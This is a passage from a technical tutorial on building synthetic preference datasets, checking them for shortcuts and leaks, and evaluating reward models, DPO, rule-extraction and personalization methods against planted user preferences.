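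Crossing is especially useful when attributes often go together. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered a model away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user wants. Its sycophancy score fell from 85 to 46, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. A dataset with only warm, flattering answers and cold, frank ones could not show whether a method had learned warmth or flattery. The builder also needs warm, frank answers and cold, flattering ones, even if they are harder to write.

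The random draws in the pasta example limit the accuracy any method can reach. Averaged over the six pairs, the user chooses the answer with the higher utility only 69% of the time. A method that had learned both weights perfectly would therefore agree with about 69% of held-out votes, which could be mistaken for failure. The builder can avoid this by scoring the method against the planted utilities instead of the votes.

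The builder can also reduce the noise by multiplying all the weights by the same number, which widens every gap but leaves the user's priorities unchanged. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, scaled its planted reward until the average probability was 0.9. Reaching 0.9 in the pasta example takes a factor of about 3.2, which makes the weights 3.2 and 1.6.

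Removing the noise completely would discard information about how strongly a user prefers one answer to another. For example, a user who values conciseness at 1.0 and British spelling at 0.9 ranks the four answers in the same order as the original user, so without noise the two would cast identical votes on all 1,200 pairs. With noise, the original user picks the concise American answer over the detailed British one 62% of the time, and the second user picks it 52% of the time.

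The pattern of noisy votes shows both the direction and strength of a preference. Most real datasets have only one vote per pair, and a single vote doesn't show strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that neural networks can still learn something about strength because they tend to treat similar pairs alike, which pools the votes for those pairs.

### Sixty users and one shared set of answers

Crossing requires many more answers as the number of attributes grows. Ten attributes with two poles each have 1,024 combinations, so crossing them for the 60 questions that Eldagla and colleagues used for their simulated users would have required 61,440 answers. They instead wrote one answer for each pole, or 20 per question and 1,200 in total, and measured where each answer fell on the other nine attributes.

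The researchers first checked whether the attributes were distinct. Each attribute had a direction, calculated from contrasting answers as described above, and they used a statistic called *effective rank* to estimate how many independent directions a set contained. Their first eleven attributes had an effective rank of only 3.48. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so a user who liked one would be almost the same as a user who liked the other. The researchers then replaced most of the general-quality attributes with stylistic ones, which gave them twelve attributes with an effective rank of 5.19. They used the ten most independent, though even these must overlap a good deal.

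Each of the 60 users has positive weights for a few attributes, negative weights for a few others and zero weight for the rest. A program generated candidate users at random and rejected any whose preferences were too similar to those of an existing user. The comparison has to account for how much answers vary on each attribute, which differs by up to a factor of five in this dataset. When the program did not account for this difference, it accepted pairs of users whose effective preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

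All users then judged the same answers, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Writing a separate pair for each user, with one answer to please and one to annoy, would defeat the test. Suppose Anna, who likes concise answers, sees only pairs written for her, and Ben, who likes detailed ones, sees only pairs written for him. No answer appears in both sets, so Anna and Ben never disagree. A single reward model could order every pair correctly by detecting which answer the writer meant to be pleasing, without learning that people differ.

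Anna and Ben disagree about which of the same two rice answers is better, so a model can predict both preferences correctly only if it uses the identity of the user. Because users judge the same answers, adding another user requires no new text.

The labels come from a planted utility that uses measurements of each answer instead of the poles the writer was aiming for. For each answer, the researchers calculated how far its embedding lay along each attribute's direction. They rescaled these numbers so that every attribute had the same spread over the 1,200 answers, then multiplied them by the user's weights and added them up.

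Suppose an invented user has a weight of 1 for conciseness and −0.5 for humour. Answer A scores 1.2 for conciseness and 0.4 for humour, so its utility is 1.2 − 0.2, or 1.0. Answer B scores −0.3 and −0.2, so its utility is −0.3 + 0.1, or −0.2. The user therefore prefers A to B by 1.2. If answer C has a utility of 0.9, the gap between A and C is only 0.1, and small measurement errors could change which one is labelled as preferred.

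Eldagla and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the gap exceeded a set margin, and always marked the answer with the higher utility as preferred. Each user could in principle compare 11,400 pairs, since 20 answers make 190 pairs for each of the 60 questions. The dataset has 14,400 pairs, an average of 240 per user.

A margin removes near-ties, while Bradley–Terry noise keeps them and makes the votes on them almost random. Removing them gives clean labels and lets a perfect method score 100%, but it also makes the test easier than real life, where people often like two answers about equally.

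A margin can also hide a weak taste. In the pasta example, a margin of 0.75 would remove every pair with a gap of 0.5, and the user would prefer the concise answer in every remaining pair. Without noise, the votes would then not show that the user also likes British spelling.

Eldagla and colleagues' test is also easier because they measured the attributes from the embeddings. The planted utility is a weighted sum of those measurements, and the method they tested looks for a weighted sum of the numbers in the same embeddings, so it can always represent the planted utility. A rambling answer counts as concise if its embedding lies far enough in the concise direction, so the test can't show whether the embeddings represent conciseness as a reader would judge it. The pasta dataset avoids this by taking its utilities from word counts and spelling. A method that reads embeddings might then fail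 because the embeddings don't distinguish "litre" from "liter", and a researcher would want to know that.

The last step is to set aside test data by whole questions, as Eldagla and colleagues did, so that a method can't succeed by memorizing training answers. In the pasta dataset, holding out 40 of the 200 questions removes all 160 of their answers from training and provides 240 pairs for the test.

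## Checking the data for shortcuts and leaks

If an accidental feature marks the preferred answer in every pair, a method can learn that feature from the training pairs and score almost perfectly on the test pairs without learning what the user likes. Holding out whole questions doesn't prevent this, because the test pairs contain the same feature.

### Brackets around the rejected answers

Eldagla and colleagues found such a mark while comparing their method with *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method for personal reward models. LoRe represents each user's taste as a weighted mix of a few scoring functions that all users share. With the preprocessing in its released code, LoRe ordered about 98% of held-out pairs correctly.

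The code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a Python list. When it assembled the text for the reward model, it included the list's brackets and quotation marks, so the model only had to detect the brackets to identify the rejected answer. In 151 of 12,999 conversation turns, the list was empty, so the rejected answer was just a pair of brackets.

After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way and dropped the empty ones, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe starts from. The inconsistent formatting had also made the shared scoring functions nearly identical, because they had all learned to detect brackets. Comparing the functions could have shown that something was wrong.

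The corrected figure can't be used directly to correct the original paper's results. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% on PRISM, compared with 58.0% for the pretrained model. Private correspondence with them indicates that the preprocessing error affected their published accuracies, but 71% is far below 98%, so it is unclear how much of the published gain would remain without the error.

The released code also had a faulty baseline. It loaded the pretrained reward model without its scoring layer and used a column of numbers from an unrelated internal layer instead. Outperforming this baseline would not show that personal rewards are better than an ordinary reward model.

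Shuffling the labels can expose a formatting leak, but only if the researcher does it before formatting the data. Randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the raw data leaves no preference to learn, so accuracy should be about 50%. The faulty code would still have put brackets around whichever answer was now labeled rejected, and accuracy would have stayed near 98%. If the researcher shuffles after formatting, the brackets surround preferred and rejected answers equally often, and the test misses the error. On the corrected data, a model that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to shuffled labels scored 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment, close to the expected 50%.

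### Length that travels with the attribute

Most accidental differences are less consistent than the brackets. For example, funny answers may tend to be longer than serious ones, so a method can do well by preferring long answers. Zhu (2026), in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, trained a small Chinese model to rewrite plain sentences in the voice of fictional characters. To keep the model from learning length instead of voice, Zhu discarded every pair whose length ratio was outside 0.6 to 1.5, so a 50-word sentence could be paired only with one of 30 to 75 words.

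This filter is no use when length is the attribute, because it would discard pairs like the two rice answers, whose length ratio is 0.36. It also misses small but consistent differences. If every funny answer is 1.4 times as long as its serious partner, all the pairs pass, and the rule "choose the longer answer" always picks the funny one.

Predicting the preferred answer from length alone is a useful baseline. On 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that word count predicted the preferred answer 50.8% of the time and character count 49.6%, so length could not explain their results.

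A dataset can still be useful when a simple baseline, such as picking the longer answer, scores high, but the researcher has to measure accuracy separately on the pairs the baseline gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. Suppose the funny answer is longer in 80% of pairs, and a method trained to prefer humour gets 85% right. If it is right on 98% of the pairs where the funny answer is longer and 33% of the others, it has mostly learned to prefer longer answers.

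Zhu also found a shortcut in the short reasoning text that the model wrote before each rewrite. This reasoning differed between the preferred and rejected versions. After 60 training steps, the model distinguished the two versions in 100% of pairs, but its style score, which counts only rewrites that keep the original meaning, was 0.610, the same as before this training.

Zhu then put the same reasoning text in front of both versions, so that only the rewrites differed. Pair accuracy now varied between 82% and 95%, and the style score rose to 0.632. The gain is small, and the test used only 150 sentences. Still, the run with lower pair accuracy produced better output, so perfect accuracy early in training is a reason to inspect the data.

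### Shortcuts that reward models have already learned

Controlled pairs can also show which shortcuts a trained model takes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five common features of chatbot writing: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each of 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites.

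Reber and colleagues, who devised this double rewrite, checked it by planting a shortcut, adding typos only to texts that began with a vowel. When a model rewrote these texts to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the reward went up. Comparing only the original and the first rewrite would suggest that the reward model penalized opening vowels. The second rewrite began with a vowel again but had no typos, and it scored the same as the first.

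Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements of each pair and took the majority. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, and three commercial chatbots used as judges. The models chose the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of cases. The reward models differed from the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness.

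The models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The chatbot judges' preference for agreement with the user was a clearer problem, because they chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. An experimenter who uses such a model as a judge or a simulated user brings these preferences into the data.

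Some of the reward models' biases probably come from small imbalances in the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the cases where only one answer had a list. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the controlled pairs, people slightly disliked the features overall, with an average correlation of −0.12 between the amount of a feature and their votes. The reward models tended to choose answers with more of a feature, with an average correlation of +0.36.

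Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models by training them further on edited pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. After this training, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for excessive agreement. With 100 human-judged pairs per feature, changes of three to five points may be due to chance.

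The increases are still plausible because the feature always loses in the added pairs. This helps when a reward model favors jargon more than people do. But the reward models already favored lists about as much as people did, and excessive agreement slightly less, so training them further against these features moved them away from human preferences.

### The same answers in training and testing

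If a researcher splits the data by pairs instead of by questions, the same answers appear in both training and testing. The pasta dataset has four answers and six pairs for each question. If someone ranks the four answers at random, ignoring conciseness and spelling, and labels the pairs by that ranking, the labels contain no general preference to learn. A test without leakage should then give 50% accuracy.

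Suppose each question has four ranked answers and the test set contains one random pair from each question. A program can count how often each answer won in the other five pairs and choose the one with more wins. If the test pair contains the answers ranked first and third, first and fourth, or second and fourth, the count gives the right choice. If it contains two neighbours in the ranking, the counts are equal and the program has to guess. It gets half the pairs right by counting and half of the rest by guessing, so its expected accuracy is 75%. If the researcher holds out whole questions, the program has no wins to count and its expected accuracy drops to 50%.

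Models memorise in practice. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe ordered 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of the held-out pairs. Eldagla and colleagues also note that a leaky split distorts comparisons with an untrained baseline, which can't benefit from the leaked answers because it never trained on them. The leak therefore makes training look more useful than it is.

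### Several names for one attribute

A dataset can have eleven named attributes and test far fewer. The effective rank that Eldagla and colleagues used to detect this starts from one direction for each attribute, all of the same length:

1. Put the directions side by side in a matrix and calculate its singular values. These measure how far the set extends along each of several perpendicular axes.
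2. Divide each singular value by their sum, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on.
3. Calculate the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Two directions at right angles have shares of 0.5 and 0.5, so their effective rank is 2. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so their singular values are √1.98 and √0.02, or about 1.41 and 0.14. This gives shares of 0.91 and 0.09 and an effective rank of 1.36. Two identical directions have an effective rank of 1, and so do two exactly opposite ones, because a method that detects one can detect the other by reversing the sign.

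The eleven attributes together had an effective rank of 3.48. The five that described general quality had an effective rank of only 1.54, so a method that succeeded on all five would have passed little more than one independent test.

A low effective rank doesn't prove that readers would confuse the attributes. The directions came from a reward model trained to give one overall score, which may push all good qualities in the same direction. A researcher can check by training a method on the "safety" pairs and testing it on the "values" pairs. If it does equally well on both, the dataset doesn't separate the two attributes for that method.

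### A second writer

Eldagla and colleagues calculated directions from two models' answers, and these directions agreed much better for some attributes than for others. The last column compares two halves of each model's own pairs, which shows how much a direction varies by chance.

| Attribute | Cosine between the two models | Cosine between halves, for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 and 0.945 |
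| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 and 0.952 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 and 0.942 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 and 0.986 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 and 0.981 |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 and 0.981 |

Repetition accounts for much of the gap between the two models. Without it, the mean cosine rises from 0.667 to 0.85. Perhaps one model repeated phrases and the other restated ideas, though the paper doesn't investigate the cause. The two models agreed on creativity almost as well as two halves of one model's output.

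Eldagla and colleagues compared eleven attribute directions with the preferences that Community Alignment's users had in common, and one result depended on which model wrote the pairs. Diversity was significantly related to those preferences with one model's pairs but not with the other's.

### Pairs that set wording against preference

Dataset builders can make use of a shortcut by writing pairs in which it gives the wrong answer. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe did this with political opinions in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026). They wanted to predict which statements a person would agree with by comparing each statement's embedding with the embedding of something the person had written. People who agree often use similar words, so a model that compares only wording can seem to recognise agreement.

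To separate opinion from wording, GPT-4o rewrote real participants' opinions in two ways. One version kept the opinion and changed the wording, while the other kept most of the wording and reversed the opinion. For example, one participant argued that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. The reversed version changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The embedding model sentence-T5-XL gave the reversed version a similarity of 0.87 to the original, compared with 0.82 for the version that kept the opinion.

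Four embedding models ordered 58% to 65% of statements correctly when tested on real votes. On 875 of the constructed conflicts, they scored 48%, 27%, 8% and 6%, so most of them usually ranked the opposite opinion as closer.

Blair and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the difference between two similarities into two parts:

difference = preference part + λ × wording part

An ordinary embedding model gives both parts equal weight, so λ is 1. Suppose the preference part is 0.10 in favour of the right statement and the wording part is 0.15 against it. The total is −0.05, as in the example about religion, and the model chooses the wrong statement. If training halves λ, the total becomes 0.025 and the model chooses the right one. The paper proves that if wording favours the wrong statement on average at every value of the preference part, any λ from 0 up to but not including 1 has a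 lower expected training penalty than a λ of 1.

Too much of this training creates the opposite shortcut. If λ falls to −1, the model scores statements higher because they use different words. In an ordinary pair, where the wording part is 0.15 in favour of the right statement, the total is then 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, and the model is wrong again. Blair and colleagues therefore stopped training early, after 750 examples. Although these examples came from a separate set of synthetic opinions, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 68.6% on the real votes and from 48.3% to 80.0% on the conflicts.

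They also varied the training examples to see what caused the improvement. Each version used the same 2,000 opinions and the same training settings.

| Words shared with the original opinion | Accuracy on real votes | Accuracy on conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Many by the agreeing version, few by the opposing one | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| Few by both | 66.0% | 74.1% |
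| Many by both | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Few by the agreeing version, many by the opposing one | 68.5% | 79.9% |

Examples whose wording pointed to the right answer also helped considerably on the conflicts, so not all of that gain comes from setting wording against preference. The conflicting examples were still clearly the best for the real votes. In a similar experiment, Blair and colleagues chose the best settings for examples without a conflict. With those settings, these examples reached 67.0% on the votes and 59.3% on the conflicts.

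The improvement on real votes is modest. Predictions became more accurate for 52% of participants and less accurate for 31%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training examples instead of GPT-4o, accuracy was 80.3% on the conflicts, which GPT-4o had written, so the result didn't depend on the same model writing both.

The same approach could work for style. If funny answers tend to be long, a builder can add short funny answers paired with long serious ones. The dataset should also keep some pairs in which the funny answer is longer, or "choose the shorter answer" becomes the new shortcut.

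### What readers notice

All these tests check for faults that somebody has already thought of, but people who read the text may notice others. Zhu had five annotators rate 450 rewrites without knowing which model had written them. An automatic classifier had given GLM-4.7, a much larger model than Zhu's, a style score of 0.958 and Zhu's model 0.730. An LLM judge scored GLM-4.7 at 4.9 out of 5 for sounding like the character and Zhu's model at 3.1.

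The human readers saw much less difference. They rated GLM-4.7 at 3.0 for naturalness and 3.2 for keeping the meaning, while Zhu's model scored 2.8 and 4.4. GLM-4.7 had packed its rewrites with words typical of the character. When asked to rephrase a sentence about having no special plans for the weekend, it added alchemy and elemental powers. Readers who see a dataset's answers without the labels can catch the same fault before anyone trains on the data.

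A builder can run these checks before publishing a dataset:

- Choose the longer answer in every pair. Unless length is the attribute, this should be right about half the time.
- Swap the labels at random in the raw data and rerun everything, including the formatting. Accuracy should be about 50%.
- Hold out whole questions, with all their answers.
- Have a second model write some of the test pairs, and report accuracy on them separately.
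- Show people unlabelled pairs in random order. Ask which answer has more of the attribute, and what else is different.

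## Testing methods that learn from preferences

Once a dataset has passed these checks, a researcher can train a method on a simulated user's choices and find out what it has learned. If the user always prefers concise answers, the method can succeed in three ways:

- It predicts which of two new answers the user will choose.
- It names the preference, for example by reporting that this user likes short answers.
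- It writes new answers that the user would like.

A method can pass one test of preference learning and fail another. A reward model can predict every choice but can't write. A chatbot with two concise answers in its prompt may write concisely without describing the style. Another may correctly report that the user likes short answers and then write a long one, such as 44 words about rice.

| Kind of method | What it must recover | How failure shows |
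|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Score gaps that match the user's choices | Held-out pairs in the wrong order, or gaps near zero |
| Direct training on pairs | A shift in what the model writes | Pairs in the right order, but new answers no closer to the pole |
| Rules in words | A description of the preference | A rule that names something else, or that a model can't apply |
| Personal models | Each user's own taste | Low accuracy for some users, which an average can hide |

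### What votes reveal about scores

A reward model has to infer scores from votes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines how far the votes allow this, starting without the assumption that the user has scores at all. Each record contains a question, a winning answer and a losing answer, so the data directly show only how often one answer beats another when somebody compares the two. The reward model has to generalise to answers that nobody compared. Even when the Bradley–Terry formula is correct, votes determine only the differences between the scores for a question, not their overall level.

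The formula also requires the gaps to add up. Suppose we add a medium-length answer to the two rice answers, and a user picks the concise answer over the medium one 73% of the time and the medium one over the detailed one 73% of the time. Both gaps are 1, so the gap between concise and detailed must be 2, and the user should pick the concise answer over the detailed one 88% of the time. If the user picks it only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates. With equally many votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores predict 61%, 61% and 72%, all of which are wrong.

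Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the closest fit of this kind, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. More data doesn't remove the remaining error. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the formula was correct and 6.6 when it wasn't.

They also show that the formula is sure to fit if the winning and losing answers to a question come from two independent sources, such as one writer who supplies good answers and another who supplies bad ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the good source's probability of producing it to the bad source's. An answer four times as likely to come from the good source scores log 4, or about 1.4.

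Two answers are not independent when one is an edited version of the other, as in many contrast datasets, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may then be wrong. This matters less if each question has only two answers, because there is only one gap to fit and no other gap can conflict with it. It matters more when questions have several answers, or when a simple reward model has to apply the same rule to every question.

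How quickly a reward model learns also depends on the size of the true gaps in the data, since a small error can't reverse a large gap, and on *connectivity*, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Pukdee and colleagues trained a small scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four versions on UltraFeedback, a general collection of comparisons that they had relabelled with a separate reward model.

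| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Although SHP had the smallest gaps, it beat the two safety-focused datasets, which cover less of what UltraFeedback tests. A contrast dataset built from extreme examples could also have narrow coverage. If every pair sets a five-word answer against a 300-word one, the gaps are large, but the data provide little information about a choice between 40 words and 60. In a simulation where the losing answers were almost always very poor, connectivity and accuracy were both low.

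### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback requires a reward model to train a chatbot. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. Their method, DPO, has the same goal as the longer procedure, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number called β, for drifting from the original model.

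For any reward r, the model that best meets this goal has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to question x, and π_ref is the same probability for the original model. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the equation gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

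Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a question, so it disappears when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a penalty that a program can calculate for each pair. For a user who prefers the concise rice answer, it is:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(concise) / π_ref(concise)] − β log [π(detailed) / π_ref(detailed)] )

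Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the concise answer 20 times as likely and the detailed one a twentieth as likely, the logarithms are about 3 and −3, their difference times β is 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.44. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 20-token answer becomes 20 times as likely when each token becomes about 16% more likely.

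Each training step aims to make the concise answer more likely and the detailed one less likely. The adjustment is larger when the model still ranks the detailed answer higher, and it shrinks as the model's preference for the concise answer grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

The loss depends only on how the relative likelihood of the two answers has changed. If the concise answer becomes half as likely and the detailed one 800 times less likely, the loss is again 0.44. The model now orders the pair correctly, but it is less likely to write the concise answer because probability has moved to answers that are not in the dataset. This would count as a success when measured by held-out accuracy. To find out whether the model has become concise, the researcher has to ask it new questions and count the words in its answers.

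The part of the score that votes don't determine has no effect on which model is best. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same best model if they differ only by an amount that is fixed for each question.

### One model that switches styles

DPO builds the preference into the weights, so a model trained on a concise user's choices writes concisely for everyone. Gallego wanted a model that could switch styles when instructed. Configurable Preference Tuning uses DPO to train the model on two versions of each pair, with opposite instructions and opposite labels, as described earlier. The model therefore has to learn which style goes with which instruction.

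The training set had 900 examples, based on four writing rubrics with three levels each (low, moderate and extremely high). One rubric rewarded unconventional writing. Its instructions asked for clear, conventional text at the low level and fragmented, illogical text at the extremely high level. The tasks were open-ended, such as designing a house for someone who lives upside down.

To test the result, Gallego had five models write under every instruction, before and after training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded each text from 0 to 100 against the full rubric. A text counted as correct if its grade fell in the intended band: up to 40 for low, above 92.5 for extremely high, and anything between for moderate. The table also gives the rank correlation between the grades and the intended levels.

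| Model | Correct band, before | Correct band, after | Rank correlation, before | Rank correlation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocinante-12B | 55% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 77% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 60% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 52% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4-14B | 68% | 77% | 0.92 | 0.93 |

All five models improved, but the correlations were already fairly high before training. The models mostly produced more of a style when the instruction called for more, but their texts often missed the target band. For Phi-4, training hardly changed the order of the levels and mainly helped its texts land in the right band. The top band is narrow, so a text graded 90 counted as a failure under the strongest instruction.

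The test used new texts but the same rubrics and instructions as the training. It shows that a model can learn twelve settings, but not whether it would follow an instruction for one it wasn't trained on. Leaving one rubric out of training and then testing the model on it would have checked this.

### Putting the preference into words

Neither a reward model nor DPO states what the user likes. Inverse Constitutional AI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, produces a short list of rules, which they call a constitution. It has five steps:

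1. A language model sees each pair with the user's choice and proposes rules that would explain it, such as "select the shorter response".
2. A program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies every remaining rule to every pair. For each pair, it records whether the rule favours one answer, the other, or neither.
5. The program drops rules that don't help to reproduce the user's choices and, by default, rules that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the best few.

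A language model then reads the final list and predicts the choices. Findeis and colleagues tested this on three datasets, each with three planted rules and ten pairs per rule. The table gives the share of choices that GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced, averaged over six runs.

| Planted preferences | Full method | Without steps 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as cats over dogs | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Shared by language models, such as polite over rude | 92.2% | 69.4% |
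| The reverse, such as rude over polite | 84.4% | 31.1% |

Without testing and filtering, the method was no better than chance on the neutral preferences and worse than chance on the reversed ones. A language model's first guesses about someone's reasons are apparently of little use until a program has checked them against the choices. However, these figures come from the same 30 pairs the method used to derive its rules, so they don't show how well the rules predict new choices.

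Because the preferences were planted, readers can also check whether the rules match them. The rules include the planted preferences for cats and lemon ice cream. The third neutral preference was supposedly green over blue, yet both the best-performing list and the median list favour answers about blue. A mistake in the labels is a more likely cause than an error by the method, because the settings that generated the data put the preferred option first for pets and ice cream, and put blue first for colours. The agreement score of 86.7% couldn't have revealed such a mistake, since it only compares predictions with the labels.

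Another rule, from one of the lists for the reversed preferences, was too narrow. It was to select incorrect details about the US capital. The planted preference was for false answers in general, but all ten pairs about truth asked for the capital of the United States, so a rule about Washington fits them as well as a rule about truth. Ten different factual questions would have distinguished the two rules.

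A low prediction score can mean either that the rules are wrong or that the model reading them is too weak to follow them. Findeis and colleagues reversed human votes from the AlpacaEval dataset, had GPT-4o derive rules from 65 pairs, and tested the rules on 65 others. GPT-4o reproduced about 66% of the reversed votes with the rules and 27% without them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same rules.

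### Hidden preferences in a writing assistant

People who use a writing assistant usually correct the draft they get and rarely compare two answers. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a test based on such corrections. GPT-4 plays a user who needs summaries or emails and has a different preference for each kind of source. For example, the user wants summaries of Wikipedia pages to be brief and use bullet points, and summaries of research papers to read like tweets and include emojis. The assistant is not told the preference or the kind of source.

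In each of 200 rounds, the assistant writes a draft. GPT-4, playing the user, decides whether the draft satisfies the hidden preference and edits it only if it doesn't. The separate decision is necessary because GPT-4 always changed something when it was simply asked to edit. The metric is the number of tokens the user inserts, deletes or replaces in each round, and lower is better.

The researchers' method, CIPHER, asks a language model after each large edit what preference would explain it. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier documents, combines the preferences it inferred from them, and adds the result to the prompt. A learned preference counts as correct if its BERTScore with the true preference is higher than with the preference for any other source. Guessing would be right 20% of the time for summaries and 25% for emails.

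| Method | Summaries: tokens edited | Summaries: preference correct | Emails: tokens edited | Emails: preference correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
| CIPHER, one earlier document | 37,637 | 57% | 12,634 | 49% |
| CIPHER, five earlier documents | 35,811 | 48% | 8,391 | 36% |
| True preference given | 6,573 | 100% | 1,851 | 100% |

In the versions that used the language model BERT to find similar documents, combining five earlier preferences reduced the editing that the assistant's writing needed but made the assistant less accurate at stating the preference. The reduction for emails could be partly luck, because there were three runs and their results differed widely.

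The measures may also be flawed. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, tested them by giving assistants every possible subset of the true preferences. An assistant that knows more of the preferences should have higher preference accuracy and lead to less editing, but the correlation between the two measures was only −0.43, where −1 would be perfect.

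Two drafts written from the same preference can need very different amounts of editing. The test can't distinguish an adequate draft from an excellent one if both pass the user's check. Four of the five summary preferences include "short", "brief" or "concise", and other terms, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway. The assistant's draft also influences the user's final text.

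Their replacement, PLUME, has the simulated user and the assistant write separate versions of each text, so the assistant learns from samples of the user's writing instead of edits. Every hidden preference has the same number of parts, the parts overlap as little as possible, and none describes a model's default style. An LLM judge rates how closely the assistant's description of the preference matches the true one. It also rates the assistant's text from −2 to 2 for each part of the true preference. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.73.

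Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also introduced a method called PROSE. The assistant writes a text, compares it with the user's text, revises its description of the preference and writes again, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and drops any part that the user's other texts don't support. The results in the table are averages over four language models and both tasks.

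| Method | Match with the true preference | Quality of the writing |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0 | −1.00 |
| CIPHER, one earlier text | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| PROSE | 1.49 | 1.07 |
| User's texts in the prompt, no description | 0 | 1.37 |
| PROSE and the user's texts | 1.37 | 1.49 |
| True preference given | 3.87 | 1.83 |

PROSE produced much better writing than CIPHER, scoring 1.07 against 0.14, although its descriptions were hardly more accurate. Much of the improvement came from the wording of the prompts. A version of PROSE that worked like CIPHER but used the new prompts scored 0.74. Checking the parts of each description against other texts added only 0.05.

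Putting the user's texts in the prompt produced better writing than PROSE did, though it didn't identify any of the user's preferences. These examples worked best for format, such as when the user wanted posts in the style of a tweet. The models that wrote descriptions of the preferences tended to miss the format itself and list its features, such as emojis and hashtags. Descriptions did better on tone, such as when the user wanted a sharply critical review. They also take up about a tenth as much of the prompt as the examples, and a user can read and correct them.

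The descriptions cannot be checked in this way on real texts, because the writers' actual preferences are unknown. In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write style rules for a larger one, using emails from the energy company Enron, articles from *The New Yorker* and Amazon reviews. The small model's rules came from comparing the larger model's default text with what the person had written. In 63% of comparisons, GPT-4o judged that these rules produced output closer to the original text than rules drawn from the person's text alone, but human judges agreed in only 52%. These results measure resemblance to the original text and cannot show whether the rules described the writers' preferences.

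### Users with opposite tastes

So far, each method has had one user to please, or one preference for each kind of text. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, planted preferences that conflict. They used three attributes with two poles each:

| Attribute | One pole | The other pole |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A child at elementary school could understand it | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
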